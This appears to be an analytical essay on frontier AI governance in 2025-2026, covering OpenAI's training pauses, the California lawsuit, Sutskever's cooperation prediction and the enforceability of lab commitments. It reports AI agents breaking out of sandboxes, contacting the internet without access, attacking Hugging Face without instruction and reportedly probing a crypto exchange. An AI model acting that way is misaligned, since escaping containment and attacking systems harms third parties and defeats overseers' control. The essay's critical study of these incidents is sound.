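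The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this within a week and paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. It expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later and said it had blocked internet access.

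The September escape was much less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI reacted faster. The pauses also show that a company under heavy competitive pressure can interrupt its most valuable work. But both pauses came after an escape, and Kahn notes that the September escape may not have been the only incident. The research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

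### How OpenAI's leaders responded

Brockman defended the company to Stratechery a few weeks before the September escape. The interviewer said OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity, because it had discussed the coming hacking-capable models in February but had not used its models to check its own sandbox. Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. He also said some of OpenAI's best engineers had designed a more secure one early in the year. He argued that if the company had used its models to test its own defences a couple of months sooner, those models would have been less capable and achieved much less. The company had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

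The point about timing is weak. A model that can break out of a sandbox can also help its owner look for holes in it. If engineers had already built a safer sandbox, Brockman needed to explain why it did not contain the July tests. He still cited OpenAI's "good track record" as a reason for confidence.

In October Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he ruled out accepting the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). The general principle is reasonable, since societies accept some misuse of cars and the internet. But it fits the July break-in at Hugging Face badly, because nobody had misused the agents, which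 attacked without being told to, and Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk. The break-in was a limited loss of control, so whether Altman's principle covers it depends on what counts as "serious".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accused the company of misleading the public about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

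The court has not ruled on these claims, but one bears on Altman's 2025 request that people look at OpenAI's record. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If he is right, people who look at the public record can see only about a third of those incidents.

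## Will rival laboratories cooperate, and who should set the limits?

Sutskever ended his TED talk by predicting that rival companies would cooperate voluntarily as AI grew more powerful. Eighteen months later, Anderson asked Altman who should decide how fast AI develops, and Altman gave several answers that are hard to reconcile. By the end of 2026, the laboratories were cooperating more than they had in 2023, but mostly through promises that nobody can enforce.

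### Sutskever's prediction

Sutskever began with two dangers. An AGI could work on the next generation of AGI, so progress might accelerate as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but in less time. A very powerful AGI might also "want to go rogue". He said OpenAI was researching ways to prevent that, but that a huge number of other laboratories were also trying to build AGI. He asked what would happen if OpenAI took every sensible precaution and the rest of the world did not.

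He answered that people's beliefs would change. Until recently, only enthusiasts had expected computers to become smarter than people. Then the public talked to a computer that understood them, and the idea spread. He expected each new generation of AI to have the same effect, including on the people who run AI companies. Once they saw what was coming, they would act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest".

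By this argument, even a selfish company has a reason to keep an AGI from escaping control, because an escaped AGI would threaten its makers along with everyone else.

Sutskever, by then running Safe Superintelligence, repeated the prediction on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies that summer, which he called a first small step. He also expected companies to become far more cautious once AI felt powerful to the people building it.

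### Why fear may not be enough

Suppose two laboratories believe that AGI could be catastrophic. Both would be safer if both slowed down. But if only one slows down, the other builds AGI first, and the slower laboratory loses its influence over how AGI turns out. A laboratory that considers its rival careless therefore has a reason to speed up, and the more dangerous it thinks AGI is, the stronger that reason.

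Game theory offers two models of this situation. In an assurance game, each laboratory would rather slow down as long as the other does too, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race no matter what the other does, and only outside enforcement can stop them. Fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because winning is worth little to a company that expects to lose control of what it builds. Sutskever's argument is sound on this point, but fear does not give either company a way to verify that the other has slowed down, and he did not propose one.

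The industry's history also gives reason for doubt, because people concerned about AI have repeatedly founded new competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted a safety-minded counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

By late 2026, much of the fear that Sutskever expected had arrived. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, cites an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They reportedly thought no regulation could pass before one, but wanted to shape the rules politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Herbst concludes that the laboratories are more afraid than ever and that none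 of them can stop. OpenAI did stop briefly in September, but a longer pause would probably require its rivals to stop too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

One of Sutskever's two examples of cooperation was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded three months before his talk. He expected competitors to share technical information that would make their AI safe.

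Rival laboratories have cooperated to some extent. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to its list of announcements. In March 2025, 17 months after Sutskever spoke, the member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, as an example of a vulnerability. Its *Progress Update* says the agreement is voluntary and covers risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

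This is the easier kind of cooperation, because a laboratory gives up very little by telling its rivals about a jailbreak. Banks likewise warn each other about fraud while competing for customers. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share more. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes its mission as identifying best practices and standards, supporting research and helping companies exchange information. That mission does not include limiting what its members build. The four founders and the two later members are all American, so an agreement among them would not restrain Chinese laboratories.

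### The promise to help a rival

Sutskever's other example was a commitment OpenAI had published five years earlier. As he described it, OpenAI would help another company instead of competing with it if that company was far ahead and computers smarter than people were very close.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter is narrower. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that came close to AGI first, but only if the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Sutskever left out the conditions about the rival's values, which matter because OpenAI would presumably decide whether they had been met. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would have too little influence, so OpenAI can also cite the Charter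 as a reason to race.

During the board crisis a month after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Even Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, according to his later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Charter's condition for helping a competitor had not been met, so this did not test the promise, but it suggests that the promise would be hard to keep.

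The promise still formally stands. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter, which describes its principles for carrying out that mission. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, welcomed this requirement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

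In April, Altman (2026) left this commitment out of a new list, *Our principles*. The list did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman also wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, since companies can work together on safety and then resume competing. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the original promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it.

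### Altman's case against a licensing agency

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. When Anderson asked at TED in 2025 whether he still supported this, Altman said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was quite the right proposal. He did not explain what he had learned. He still wanted outsiders to test very advanced models for safety, and suggested that the companies themselves might design the system.

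This drops the licensing agency, the part of the proposal that could stop a company from going ahead. An outside tester can only report what it finds.

OpenAI has since acted on the part that Altman kept. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four research organisations, including METR, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It should give the testers much better access than outsiders normally get, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

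The companies are also designing their own standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The laboratories had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

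FINRA is effective largely because of government oversight. A federal agency supervises it, and most brokers cannot legally do business with the public unless they belong to it. A voluntary version for AI laboratories would have no power over a laboratory that refused to join, and little over its members, who could leave.

### Harris's charge, and the summit Altman declined

Anderson also put to Altman Tristan Harris's argument that laboratory leaders all regard advanced AI as inevitable, and so believe they must try to win the race as responsibly as they can. He asked whether Altman felt this way, and whether companies could agree to slow down together.

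Altman replied that talk of a "crazy race" was a caricature. Companies delay products and hold back capabilities all the time, he said, and most of the laboratories communicate with each other, with one exception that he did not name. But in his examples, companies delayed their own products for their own reasons. Anderson had asked about a collective slowdown, and Altman did not say whether he saw a way to achieve one.

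Altman had also come close to conceding Harris's point earlier in the interview. He compared AI to a discovery in fundamental physics that the world now knows about, and said that it was "going to happen". He argued that people should be cautious but not fearful, or others who used AI would overtake them. This is roughly the belief Harris described. To end the race, the companies would need to change course together, because if only one executive gave up that belief, the other companies would still be racing.

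Anderson then asked whether Altman would attend a small summit of ethicists, technologists and laboratory leaders to agree on safety limits. Altman said he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted. He thought small elite summits had made too many decisions in the past, and that AI could instead talk to everybody on earth and learn what they valued. Anderson objected that large crowds also cause harm they don't foresee. Altman answered that this was also true of a hundred people in a room, and he hoped AI would help users by asking them to consider how their choices affect others.

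Users' views are a reasonable guide to some questions, such as how violent a generated picture may be. They are less useful for deciding whether to train a model that could improve itself, since users know little about unreleased models and most people were not users. OpenAI would also choose the questions and interpret the answers. Even a perfect survey of ChatGPT's users would not bind Google or Anthropic, so it could not solve the problem Anderson asked about.

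Altman's view on public control has been fairly stable. In May 2023, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the public should set the limits on superintelligence democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In August 2026, he was still warning against leaving control to a handful of companies, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reports. He has been much less clear about how the public would exercise control.

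Altman was no clearer about his own authority. He turned the question of who had granted it back on Anderson, who then asked which values should reassure people that someone with so much power was entitled to it. Altman said that OpenAI was "one voice in this AI revolution", that it had made mistakes and that it had mostly done what it set out to do. This defends the company's performance, which doesn't establish that Altman is entitled to his power. Anderson then said he worried that competition might make it impossible to develop AI at the right pace, but he ended by asking what having so much power felt like. Altman said it felt "shockingly the same as before" and didn't address the worry about competition.

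### Marcus's global regulator

Gary Marcus had proposed a more direct solution in his TED2023 talk: a global, nonprofit and neutral agency for AI that would do research as well as set rules. He compared AI with medicines, which companies must test in stages before selling them widely. A month later, Marcus testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing, where both supported a new regulator.

A neutral agency could provide the verification missing from Sutskever's argument. If inspectors could confirm that every laboratory had slowed down, a cautious company would have less reason to fear that its rivals were pulling ahead. The agency would also be a better answer than Altman's to the question about authority, at least if governments that answer to their citizens set it up. Getting governments to create it would be difficult, because countries are competing too and each may suspect the others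 of hiding their most advanced work.

Altman has since moved back towards this idea. In October 2026 he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*: an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; a merger of the main laboratories; or a single company getting so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the same meeting, reports that Altman preferred the international agency and opposed control by one company. He also told staff that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind while waiting for an agreement. A company with this view may sincerely want a collective limit but keep racing until there is one.

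### The record of 2026

Altman publicly expressed his preference for international rules in an address to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Altman had earlier rejected small elite summits, though the Council itself has only 15 members.

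Six days later, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments are voluntary.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. To be enforceable, the proposal would need to specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter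 than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify any of these.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and lower scores are better. Laboratories can calculate it easily, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do once it has tools, more time to reason or hundreds of copies working together. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, even though they were asking for limits on it.

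Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same day calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. These delays are short, but they are better evidence for Sutskever's prediction than a proposal is, because they slow Anthropic down whether or not its rivals follow.

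Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, after their models had found weaknesses in it. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This is close to what Sutskever predicted, since two fierce competitors had responded together to a danger both could see. They did not announce a pause in the research, although the US National Security Agency had reportedly asked for one.

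Other events suggest the opposite. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so its later delay looks more like a choice about one model than a general rule. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic has behaved as one would expect of a company that fears both AI and losing the race, though the number and prominence of the signers do not prove their charge. The laboratories also kept releasing models quickly. Anthropic released a new flagship model on 9 November, and by 18 November Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks.

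### Which commitments bind anyone?

| Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, March 2025 | Apparently nobody, since it is voluntary |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Probably nobody, though California can insist that OpenAI publish it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law, though companies may not want to anger the government |
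| Limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | Nobody, since it is only a proposal |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Joint statement on cryptography, December 2026 | The two companies |
| OpenAI's agreement with California, October 2025 | California, through the state's courts |
| Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | California, through penalties |

OpenAI's agreement with California has the clearest legal force. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence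 that it had staff of its own. The agreement also binds only OpenAI, so it leaves open Sutskever's question about everyone else.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, applies to several companies, but each company writes the framework that the state enforces against it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI responded with a weaker version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the original to working with outsiders who evaluate its models and test its safeguards, but in the version California can enforce, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
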